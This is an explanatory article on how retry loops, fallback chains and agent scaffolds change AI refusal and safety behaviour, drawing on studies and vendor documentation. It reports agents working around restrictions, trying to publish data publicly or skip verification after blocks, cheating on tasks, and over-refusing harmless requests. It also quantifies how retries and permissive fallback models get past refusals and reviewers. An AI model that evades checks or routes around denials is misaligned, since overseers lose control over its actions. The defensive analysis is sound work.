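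Persistence has also become more of a problem as models work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to run for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring that reviews a whole run instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped. However, these were restrictions in the model's environment, not refusals by the model.

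The best evidence on refusals, however, comes from one of Jordan's experiments, in which a model first refused a large request and the user then made a smaller one that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The first refusal stayed in the conversation. Across 399 combinations of model and request, none of the six models became significantly more likely to comply than when the user made the smaller request directly. Claude Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points.

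Jordan tested models on 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about real institutions, and the result depended on the model. After refusing a larger version, Opus 5 answered 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. A refusal on an unrelated topic significantly lowered compliance in five of the nine models tested. Jordan also cites a study of harmful conversations in which attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time after an initial refusal and 54.7% otherwise. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the refusal, because models are more likely to refuse the requests on which they are hardest to persuade.

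A refusal in the prompt therefore often helps the model refuse the next request. This protection could be weaker in a retry loop, which repeats the same request and reports the refusal as an error, whereas Jordan's user asked for less after a refusal and never called it an error.

### When a later attempt restores the safe answer

A follow-up can also bring a model back to following its rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, used 12 models as purchasing assistants under a regulation that favored certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. When an employee asked the assistant to double-check its choice, the models kept compliant choices 80% to 100% of the time and often changed noncompliant choices to compliant ones. One model, GLM 4.7 Flash, did the reverse.

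But what the employee says matters. When the rule was worded as information, the fine was small and the employee mentioned an urgent deadline, each of the 12 models followed the rule at most 9% of the time. "Required field missing" differs from both a neutral request to double-check and an appeal to urgency, and these results don't settle which it resembles more.

Models sometimes take back a concession while the pressure continues. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, the model agreed with the user at some point in 16.5% of cases but still agreed at the end in only 13.2%, so about a fifth of the concessions did not last.

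A typical retry loop gets little benefit from a model reconsidering its answers. The loop asks again if the model returns to refusing after a partial answer, but it stops once the model gives a full answer, so the model has no later turn in which to reconsider. A loop could benefit only if it asked the model to review an answer before accepting it, and even a neutral question might also change some good answers.

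### The missing comparison

None of these experiments sends a refusal of a harmful request back to the model as a formatting error and compares the result with resampling. A direct test would give the same refused requests the same number of attempts under three conditions: no feedback, a message about missing fields, and a message that correctly identifies the response as a refusal. Comparing the first two would show whether the error message has any effect beyond repetition. Comparing the second and third would show whether the message is harmful because it misdescribes the refusal. Including requests that the model refused by mistake would show whether the feedback also recovers useful answers.

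Until someone runs such a test, the size of the effect on refusals is unknown, and it could be negative for some models. There is better evidence that accurate feedback helps in related cases. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), explaining why a safety check had denied an action reduced total blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised legitimate recoveries from 34 to 48.

Giving the model an acceptable way to stop can have a much larger effect. When *ImpossibleBench* let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The summary program could similarly include a field where the model can decline and give its reason, so that a refusal passes the accept test and the program can handle it as a refusal. The flagging option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a developer would have to check that their model uses the field.

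## How current tools handle refusals: retries, fallback models and stopping rules

The summary program retries refusals by accident, but several widely used tools do so by design. Their makers document the settings as ordinary ways to keep a program running, and the settings do recover some answers that a model refused to give by mistake. The tools differ in what triggers another attempt, which model makes it and what ends the retries.

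### Retry settings in LiteLLM and Inspect

LiteLLM is software that lets a program call models from many companies through a single interface. If one model fails, LiteLLM can pass the request to another. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes separate fallback lists for prompts that are too long, for content-policy errors and for all other errors, such as rate limits. In one example, a single line of configuration redirects requests to Claude Opus 5 when a model on Microsoft's Azure service rejects them for content-policy reasons.

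That list applies only to errors, so it misses refusals that the model writes as ordinary text. To catch these, developers can write their own test for whether to accept an answer. An example in LiteLLM's documentation, titled "Fallback to uncensored model if llm refuses to answer", marks an answer as failed if it contains the phrase "i don't think i can answer", then sends the request to MythoMax, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

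The example is old, since it starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo. As printed, it would probably also miss most refusals, because Python is case-sensitive and "I" is normally capitalized. But it is designed to reject refusals, whatever the reason for them. The documentation presents it as a routine check, next to a rule that rejects overlong input.

Combining retries with fallbacks also multiplies the number of calls. One of LiteLLM's sample configurations retries a failed call three times on each model before moving to the next, so a request that kept failing could lead to 12 calls across three models. LiteLLM lets developers cap the number of fallbacks. Its spending log records the model the program originally requested and how many fallbacks followed, but neither entry shows whether the cause was a refusal or something else, such as a busy server.

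The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) develops Inspect, a framework for testing models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes Inspect's `retry_refusals` setting, which controls how many times an agent retries after a refusal. By default, the built-in agent `deepagent` retries up to three times, while `react`, another built-in agent, doesn't retry. The same model can get up to four attempts at each step with `deepagent` but only one with `react`, which can change its test score.

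A second setting, `fail_on_refusal`, makes refusals easy to notice by raising an error. Without it, a task that ends in a refusal typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed. When a tester uses both settings with three retries, the error appears only after four refusals in a row.

### When a classifier declines a request to Claude

Anthropic's fallback feature is more selective. Suppose the summary program uses Claude Fable 5, and the chemical spill bulletin triggers its biology classifier. If the developer has set the `fallbacks` option to "default", the request goes through these steps, according to Anthropic's documentation:

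1. The classifier declines the request and reports a category, in this case "bio". Only a classifier decline starts a fallback. If the server is overloaded, the program receives an ordinary error.
2. Anthropic's server looks up the model it recommends for that category. If there is none, the refusal stands.
3. The server sends the same request to the recommended model, which may decline it too.
4. The program receives one response, which names the model that produced it, marks the handoff and lists every attempt.
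5. For about an hour, later turns in the conversation normally go straight to the second model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing.

One category without a recommended fallback is "reasoning_extraction", which covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt instead. A harmless program can trigger these declines by asking for JSON with a field called "reasoning". If the summary program asked for that field, it might get a decline for document after document, and resending the same prompt would not help.

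Developers can also name up to three fallback models themselves, but only from those Anthropic permits for the requested model. They can't use this feature to send requests to an uncensored model, although they could do so with their own code. Fallback stays off on the API until a developer turns it on, but it is on by default in Claude's apps, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains. App users see a notice when the model changes. If they turn the feature off, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

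In a billing guide for the June version of the feature, Anthropic notes that refusals by the model itself carry the same stop reason as classifier declines. Retry code that developers write themselves would therefore forward both kinds to the next model if it checks only the stop reason.

### Changes since June

Anthropic has revised its fallback feature several times in six months. When Fable 5 launched in June, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs) all went to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In its documentation from that month, Anthropic told API developers to name the fallback model themselves. It later added default routing by category. Biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still go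 to Opus 4.8.

Simon Willison describes a safeguard in Fable 5 that originally could limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. After widespread criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. When a safeguard is hidden, a program running a retry loop can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one, so it might keep retrying.

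### What a refusal costs

On June 2, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before any output. On September 24, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, it resumed charging for these refusals in the biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction categories. Cybersecurity refusals remain free if they arrive before any output.

Charges for refusals deter large-scale circumvention, but they do little to restrain an ordinary retry loop or an attacker who uses short prompts. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, the 412-token sample refusal in the documentation would cost 0.4 cents. Five such refusals would cost about 2 cents, and 10,000 would cost $41. Attacks with very long prompts could be expensive. If each prompt had 100,000 tokens, 10,000 refusals would cost $10,000, before any discount for cached text.

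Rate limits may discourage retries more than prices do, since declined requests count toward them even when they are free. Pricing also encourages developers to switch models after a refusal. Switching normally means paying to store the conversation in a new cache, but Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for that extra cost, which developers don't get for retrying the first model.

### Three models in a chain

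A chain of models can be much more permissive than its first member. Suppose that three models refuse 99%, 95% and 80% of a set of harmful requests, and that each request moves to the next model after a refusal. If the refusals are independent, the chance that all three refuse is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.752,

so the chain answers about 25% of the requests. The first model alone would answer 1%.

Models trained for similar purposes probably refuse many of the same requests. In the extreme case, the stricter models refuse everything the most permissive one refuses, and the chain then refuses 80%.

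| How the refusals overlap | All three refuse | At least one answers |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 74% | 26% |
| Independent | 75% | 25% |
| Fully | 80% | 20% |

Overlap makes little difference here because most of the answers come from the last model. In the independent case, the first model answers 1% of the requests, the second 5% and the third 19%. Without the third model, the chain would answer only 6%. A developer who wants a safer chain should look first at its most permissive model, because the chain can never refuse more often than that model.

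Retrying each model adds to the effect. If the software goes through the whole chain three times and all nine attempts are independent, the share of requests that get an answer rises from 25% to 57%.

The chain also discards the evidence that an earlier refusal provides, because Anthropic's server sends the second model the same request without a note that another model's classifier declined it. A developer could use that evidence by applying a stricter safety filter to any answer that follows a refusal. Requests refused by mistake would then take longer to answer, but the extra checking would go to the requests most likely to need it.

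### Is a less capable model a safer one?

Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capabilities, so a request that is too risky for Fable 5 may be acceptable for a fallback model that can't help as much. Its case for fallback therefore doesn't depend on the second model refusing as often as the first. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, while Opus 5 has less biological capability. In June, Axios reported the same reasoning about Opus 4.8.

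There are good arguments for this fallback. Anyone who can choose between Claude models can already send the request to Opus 5, so the fallback saves a step without giving access to anything new. The classifiers are also deliberately broad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so people asking about lab results or schoolwork often got the fallback model. A more precise classifier, released in August, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so most of the earlier fallbacks seem to have been for requests Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer.

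A more precise classifier also changes the mix of flagged requests. Suppose that 1,000 flagged requests include 20 harmful ones, and a new classifier stops flagging 850 of the benign ones. The harmful share of flagged requests rises from 2% to 13%. Automatic fallback still sends the same 20 harmful requests to the second model, but far fewer benign requests now benefit from it for each harmful one.

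The second model also has to be much less capable to make up for refusing less often. If two chained models independently refuse 99% and 80% of harmful requests, the first answers one in every 100 and the fallback answers about 20 more. If only one in 20 of those additional answers were as dangerous as an answer from the first model, the fallback would double the harm. The reasoning is plausible, but outsiders can't tell from it how large the remaining risk is, because Anthropic's documentation gives neither the refusal rate of its fallback models on flagged requests nor a measure of how dangerous their answers are.

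Falling back to a weaker model works best as a safeguard against harms that require rare expertise. A small model may be useless for designing a pathogen but still able to write an effective threatening letter. For requests like the letter, switching models mainly changes which refusal policy applies. Anthropic's routing allows for this, because it can let the refusal stand in some categories. In LiteLLM's example, the second model, MythoMax, is chosen because it is permissive, so the only protection is the limit of its abilities.

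The argument about access is weaker when users can't choose their model. If a company's customers can reach only one assistant, a fallback gives them answers they might not otherwise get through that service. The models are also not fully separate, because when a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already written.

The gap in capability has to be checked again whenever the fallback model changes, as happened when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 for biology. Fallback models have their own safeguards, and Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, so a harmful answer from the second model may still have consequences for the user.

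### After a blocked action

An agent can respond to a failure by trying a different action, which makes its retries harder to predict than those of the summary program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A safety check blocked the attempt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose deployment failed a preliminary check, and which tried again with an option that skipped verification.

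In both cases the agent was responding to an ordinary error. If software reports a safety denial as just another error, the agent may look for a way around the denial too. Current coding agents therefore handle denials separately and limit how many an agent can accumulate.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that restricts the files and networks it can reach. It requests approval to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second agent reviews these requests instead of the user. If the reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by other means. It may continue with a materially safer alternative, or it must stop and ask the user. If the review times out, Codex is told that a timeout alone does not show that the action is unsafe.

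The software interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews of the same turn. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate how rarely this should matter with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
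| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied by the reviewer | 7 |
| Denied, and Codex continued with a safer alternative | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three. The ratios depend on the task and the sandbox, and seven denials are too few to reliably estimate how agents respond to them. But at a denial rate of about 1%, the chance of unrelated denials in any given three consecutive reviews is roughly one in a million. When an agent reaches the limit, the denials probably have a common cause, such as an agent that keeps pursuing the same goal or a reviewer that lacks relevant information.

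The limit also matters because the reviewer makes mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, it denied 90.3% of synthetic actions in which an agent exceeded what the user wanted. If each attempt at such an action had an independent 9.7% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be 26% after three attempts and 64% after ten. Real attempts are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but stopping early still gives the agent fewer chances. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

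### Consecutive and total limits

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar system called auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions that might otherwise need the user's approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total during a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Anthropic's engineering account and August announcement both give these limits, and its current documentation on permission modes adds that users can't change them.

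According to the September version of the Anthropic documentation, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, while the total count persists for the session and resets only when it reaches its own limit.

A total count of blocked actions is necessary because agents do a lot of harmless work between blocks. Suppose the classifier blocks an agent from uploading a report to an outside site, and the agent spends an hour on approved work before trying again. The approved actions reset the consecutive count, so it never gets above one, even if this happens all night. The total keeps growing, and eventually the tool brings in a person.

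Codex uses its window of 50 reviews for a similar purpose. The window triggers when the denial rate within it reaches 20%. Old denials drop out, so a few mistaken ones spread over a long turn don't add up to the limit. Claude Code instead counts every block until the total reaches its limit. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of benign ones. At that rate, mistakes alone would bring a session to 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls, which could be a nuisance in very long sessions.

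A total limit of 20, however, gives a persistent agent many chances. At launch, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorized. If attempts were independent and each had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. Correlation between attempts would again lower these figures, and the 17% is itself uncertain because the sample is small and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Even so, the total limit is better at stopping endless attempts than at keeping the risk low.

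Both companies allow more than one denial because many denials are mistaken or easy to resolve. Anthropic points out that after a mistaken block, the agent only has to retry once, whereas ending the session each time would ruin long tasks. It also says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A person can supply that information, which the agent can't do just by retrying.

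### Handing the decision to a person

When a stopping rule hands a decision to a person, its effectiveness depends on how carefully that person reviews it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their usual prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

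The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. The study also covered routine prompts, whereas a prompt that follows three blocks is rare, and the earlier blocks serve as a warning. Users seem to pay more attention to less common decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Escalation probably works best when it is rare and the user can see what the classifier blocked.

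A person can also make a retry legitimate by granting authority that the agent lacks. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of a recently denied action. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer can still deny the retry. Claude Code's classifier similarly distinguishes general from specific permission. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an agent told to "clean up the repo" is not authorized to overwrite a branch's history with a force push unless the user specifically asks for one, as in "force-push this branch". Some rules, including the built-in one against sending data outside the organization, apply whatever the user says.

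Claude Code can't ask a user about blocked actions during an unattended run. When auto mode launched, the tool ended such runs once they reached a denial limit. According to the current documentation, Claude now keeps working without carrying out the blocked action. This prevents a few mistaken blocks from ending a long job, but it also removes the automatic stop when nobody is watching. Developers who run agents this way need their own limit. Claude Code can notify their software of each denial, so the software could count denials and end the run.

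### Setting limits for the summary program

The developer of the summary program could combine these remedies without much code. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, nearly all the benefit came from the first retry, so a limit of two attempts would be enough, whether the second goes to the same model or another. The limit should cover retries by every layer of software, including a gateway such as LiteLLM.

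After a second refusal, the program could queue the document for human review. If attempts were independent, the queue would contain about 121 of the 10,000 requests, most of them harmful. If 85% of requests always got the same outcome on every attempt, it would contain about 522, most of them benign. The developer should measure how often refusals repeat before estimating the reviewers' workload.

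The program also needs to keep a record of refusals after each request ends. Otherwise, a document resubmitted the next day gets the full number of retries again. Keeping this record in the conversation is unreliable. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose a restriction stated by the user when it shortens a long conversation, and recommends a separate deny rule for anything that must hold. The summary program could store the number of refusals for each document and each user in its own database.

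Per-user records are especially useful when many people share one account with a model provider. In October, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a company identify the customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict one customer instead of the whole company.

Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and raising an alert when the gap between the two counts grows. This monitoring helps find users whose requests went unanswered. To look for harm, the developer should read a sample of the answers that came after a refusal, because users would not have received them without the retry loop.

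## Whether a scaffold makes the same model less safe

A retry loop is one part of a scaffold, and the other parts can also change whether a model refuses. To measure their combined effect, researchers send the same requests to the same model with and without a scaffold. The results range from almost no change to a 70-percentage-point rise in the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

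### Three scaffolds on four benchmarks

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study first published in March and revised in October, tested six models on four sets of questions. The sets covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), agreement with a user's opinions, and refusals (XSTest and OR-Bench). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The tools in this test were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
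- A critic scaffold, in which a second copy of the model checks the answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analyzed 60,112 of the 62,808 records collected. Most of the excluded records came from the wrong model or were empty. The share of safe answers was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the share to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

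The effect varied widely between models. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro gained slightly. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which could have favored that model, but the overall drop is still 5.6 points when Opus 4.6 is excluded.

### How Gringras traced the drop

Three of the four question sets are multiple choice. Gringras recorded the text of 1,285 calls to three of the models and searched it for answer options. In the map-reduce runs, 75 of the 150 original inputs contained options, but only 8 of the 423 worker inputs did. So the workers were answering open-ended questions, and the final call, which still had the options, had to match their answers to one of them.

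Gringras then added the options back to every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models.

| Model | Safe answers, no scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
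| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, this recovered about 60% of the lost answers. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras called the result "actually a format finding". The October revision is rightly more cautious. The new prompts changed more than the format, since they also told the workers to consider the options. The earlier claim also relied on a separate comparison in which every worker saw the whole question, so that comparison could not show the effect of removing the options.

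Open-ended questions don't lower safety scores by themselves. When Gringras asked matched questions in open-ended and multiple-choice formats, the open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ and 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA, although a model graded the open-ended answers while a program checked the multiple-choice ones. Map-reduce seems to lower scores because it switches formats partway through a task.

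### The refusal questions

Only 500 of the 2,617 questions test refusals, and 375 of those are harmless requests that a model should answer. Map-reduce raised the score on this set by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2's mistaken refusals, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because the set has three harmless requests for each harmful one, the score can rise even when a model refuses fewer harmful requests. A scaffold that cut every refusal rate by ten points would raise the score by five.

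None of the three scaffolds treats a refusal as a reason to retry. The critic scaffold comes closest because it allows a second attempt after feedback, but its critic checks for unsafe content, whereas the summary program's parser checks for missing fields. The critic's near-zero effect is therefore little reassurance for a developer whose loop reports refusals as errors.

Another of Gringras's experiments suggests that the instructions in the extra calls matter more than the number of calls. A chain of four calls with neutral instructions changed accuracy on BBQ by less than four points for every model. A four-call chain with instructions to review the answer aggressively for bias lowered accuracy by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2), mostly on questions where the passage contained the answer.

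### Fifty chemistry requests

Scaffolds had much larger effects in a test of plainly harmful requests. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, 2026) put four GPT models into five scaffolds built for scientific research. They sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, and three GPT-5.5 judges assessed the answers. The table shows ASR@3 for the requests sent as written.

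| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request counts for two points, so the small differences mean little. DrugAgent's effect is far too large to be due to chance on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but it is zero on GPT-6-Luna. STELLA makes almost no difference to any model.

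DrugAgent lowered GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate from 46.0% to 8.7%, as measured by a keyword search, without raising the number of harmful answers. The additional responses may have been poor answers. DrugAgent lowered accuracy on a science test for all three models with a baseline, and GPT-5.2 fell from 62% to 28%. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve.

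The pattern changed when an automated attacker revised each request in response to the model's answers. On GPT-5.5, the attacker's success rate rose from 2% without a scaffold to between 38% and 60% with one. It rose from 10% to between 28% and 66% on GPT-5.6-Luna, and from 2% to between 8% and 30% on GPT-6-Luna. On GPT-5.2, the rate was 56% without a scaffold and between 36% and 76% with one. STELLA had no effect on direct requests to GPT-5.5, but the attacker succeeded 54% of the time with STELLA on that model.

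These figures come from one search per request, which Lee and colleagues did not repeat because of the cost. The 2% for GPT-5.5 also looks too low as a measure of what an attacker could achieve, because a simple fixed rewording got harmful answers from the bare model on 26% of the requests in three attempts. The scaffolds probably made the model easier to attack, but by less than the measured rise from 2%.

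### Retrieved documents

Two other studies tried to identify which features of an agent weaken refusals. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small or inexpensive models access to Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 75% to 90% of the time without search, but only 57% to 67% with one of the web agents. Telling the models to consider safety before searching and answering reversed most of the drop for three of them and none of it for the other two.

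Llama 3.2 refused less often after retrieving a single document. Retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds lowered refusals only slightly more, and better search results did not restore them to their earlier level. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its amount or accuracy. However, they acknowledge that part of the cause may be the agent's instructions to search and answer, which the bare model lacked. Testing an agent with the same instructions but an empty search result would measure the effect of the instructions without retrieved text.

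### Tool descriptions

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating a component of the scaffold. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the paper's harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The agent's prompt added a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and descriptions of the tools in JSON.

They added these parts one at a time and looked inside the model, using the kind of refusal direction that Coalson and Hong worked with. They measured how often a harmful request scored higher along that direction than a harmless one, where 50% is chance.

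| Prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful request scores higher |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 92.7% |
| With role description | 93.3% |
| With tool-use instructions as well | 89.1% |
| With JSON tool descriptions as well | 74.0% |
| Same, but tools described in plain text | 88.5% |
| Same, but JSON filled with nonsense words | 77.6% |

A chatbot prompt of similar length scored 91.6%, so length doesn't explain the drop. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text reversed most of the drop, but replacing their content with nonsense did not, so the cause is probably the JSON format rather than the tools' purpose. Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to treat this format as a cue to act. When they shifted the model's internal values in the opposite direction, its refusal rate rose from 5% to 47.5%.

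The effect on behavior is less consistent across models. Pan and colleagues had four models judge whether a request was safe before acting on it, with the tools described in either JSON or plain text. Plain text raised the average refusal rate from 45.0% to 70.6%, but most of the increase came from the two small open models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.2% to 72.2% and Qwen3 8B from 36.9% to 73.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash rose only nine points, and GPT-5.4-mini fell from 66.4% to 57.4%. JSON tool descriptions probably weaken refusals in small open models, but the evidence is too weak to say the same of larger commercial ones.

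### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Most of Gringras's questions require the model to pick the right option, so it can fail them without having to decide whether to refuse. The chemistry requests test almost nothing but that decision. Results on ordinary rule-following resemble Gringras's averages. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, and the average share of correctly handled cases stayed between 87.3% and 92.1%. For one Qwen model, however, the share ranged from 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy to 93.6% when a reviewer checked its work.

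Scoring methods can create or remove an effect. Gringras originally identified refusals with a keyword search, then switched to a judge model, as registered. The two methods agreed poorly, and the keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. An agent may also object politely but still take the harmful action. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) counts this as compliance if the model makes the tool call, but a keyword search might count it as a refusal. Risk can also change while the refusal rate stays the same. In *ANCHOR* (2026), models never refused in either of two scaffolds, but moving GLM-4.5 from one to the other raised its catastrophic risk rating from 60.7 to 71.0.

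Evidence is mixed on whether newer models resist scaffolds better. DrugAgent had a smaller effect on GPT-6-Luna than on the older GPT-5.2. However, *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tested 51 combinations of coding models and scaffolds, found that the choice of scaffold mattered more for the safety of stronger models, because weaker ones were vulnerable in all of them. Models of similar age can also differ. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often agents damaged correct work after a false accusation. Grok 4.5's rate was 27.3% in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% in every scaffold tested.

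Scaffolds also differ in what they are designed to do. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tested one that lets the model run a safety check before acting and gives it a tool for refusing. Without any retraining of the models, the scaffold raised refusals of harmful tasks from 0% to 92% for GPT-4o and to 91% for GPT-5. It also raised refusals of harmless tasks from 0% to 19% for GPT-4o and to 24% for GPT-5. GPT-5's harm score fell only from 0.11 to 0.06, so many of its new refusals probably replaced attempts that would have done little harm. By contrast, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 finished more tasks but behaved less safely in Codex than in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, because it took many more actions in Codex.

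Which scaffold appears safer can depend on when the measurement stops. *AgentHazard* (2026) ran one Qwen model in several scaffolds and scored its behavior as the steps accumulated. At the first measurement, the rate of harmful behavior was lower in OpenClaw than in Claude Code (29.9% versus 33.5%), but it later peaked higher in OpenClaw (68.1% versus 48.3%).

### Why one component is hard to blame

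Most of these comparisons swap whole scaffolds. *MedicalHarness* (2026) explicitly treats prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules as parts of the scaffold under comparison. Swapping the whole scaffold is the right choice for someone deciding which product to use, but it can't show which part caused a difference.

Removing a scaffold's parts one at a time doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues disabled STELLA's external tools, which changed the attacker's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 54% to 52%, and then its memory, which changed the rate to 56%. Disabling Biomni's tools raised its rate from 56% to 60%. These rates are all far above the 2% for the model without a scaffold, so the cause lies elsewhere or in a combination of parts. Lee and colleagues say they don't know which components are responsible, and they point out that removing one part of a scaffold can disrupt the others.

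The effect of retries is especially hard to separate because it depends on how often the model refuses under the rest of the scaffold. Suppose a bare model answers a harmful request 2% of the time, a scaffold's prompts raise this to 20%, and attempts are independent.

| | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2% | 9.6% |
| With the scaffold's prompts | 20% | 67.2% |

Adding retries to the bare model lowers the score by 7.6 points, while adding them to the scaffold lowers it by 47.2. The prompts and the retries amplify each other, so neither figure is the true effect of retrying. A developer who tested retries only on the bare model would greatly underestimate the risk in the finished product.

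Lee and colleagues' data show this pattern. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to an average of 1.3% of direct requests on a single attempt, and to 2% at least once in three attempts. In DrugAgent, those rates were 50.0% and 72%. Two more attempts therefore added less than one percentage point without the scaffold and 22 points with it.

### The missing test of the retry step

No study described here isolates the effect of retrying after a refusal. Lee and colleagues come closest with three attempts, but these were separate runs made whether or not the model refused. Gringras varied the scaffold's structure and instructions, Yu and colleagues varied retrieval, and Pan and colleagues varied the description of tools.

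The method for such a test already exists. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) switched completion checks on and off within one scaffold and kept everything else fixed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) did the same for retries after tool faults, adding up to two automatic retries to a coding agent and repeating the same 102 tasks. When the fault was temporary, the agent recovered every time with or without the retries, so without the comparison the recoveries would have seemed to be due to the retries. The retries made no significant difference to the number of tasks completed.

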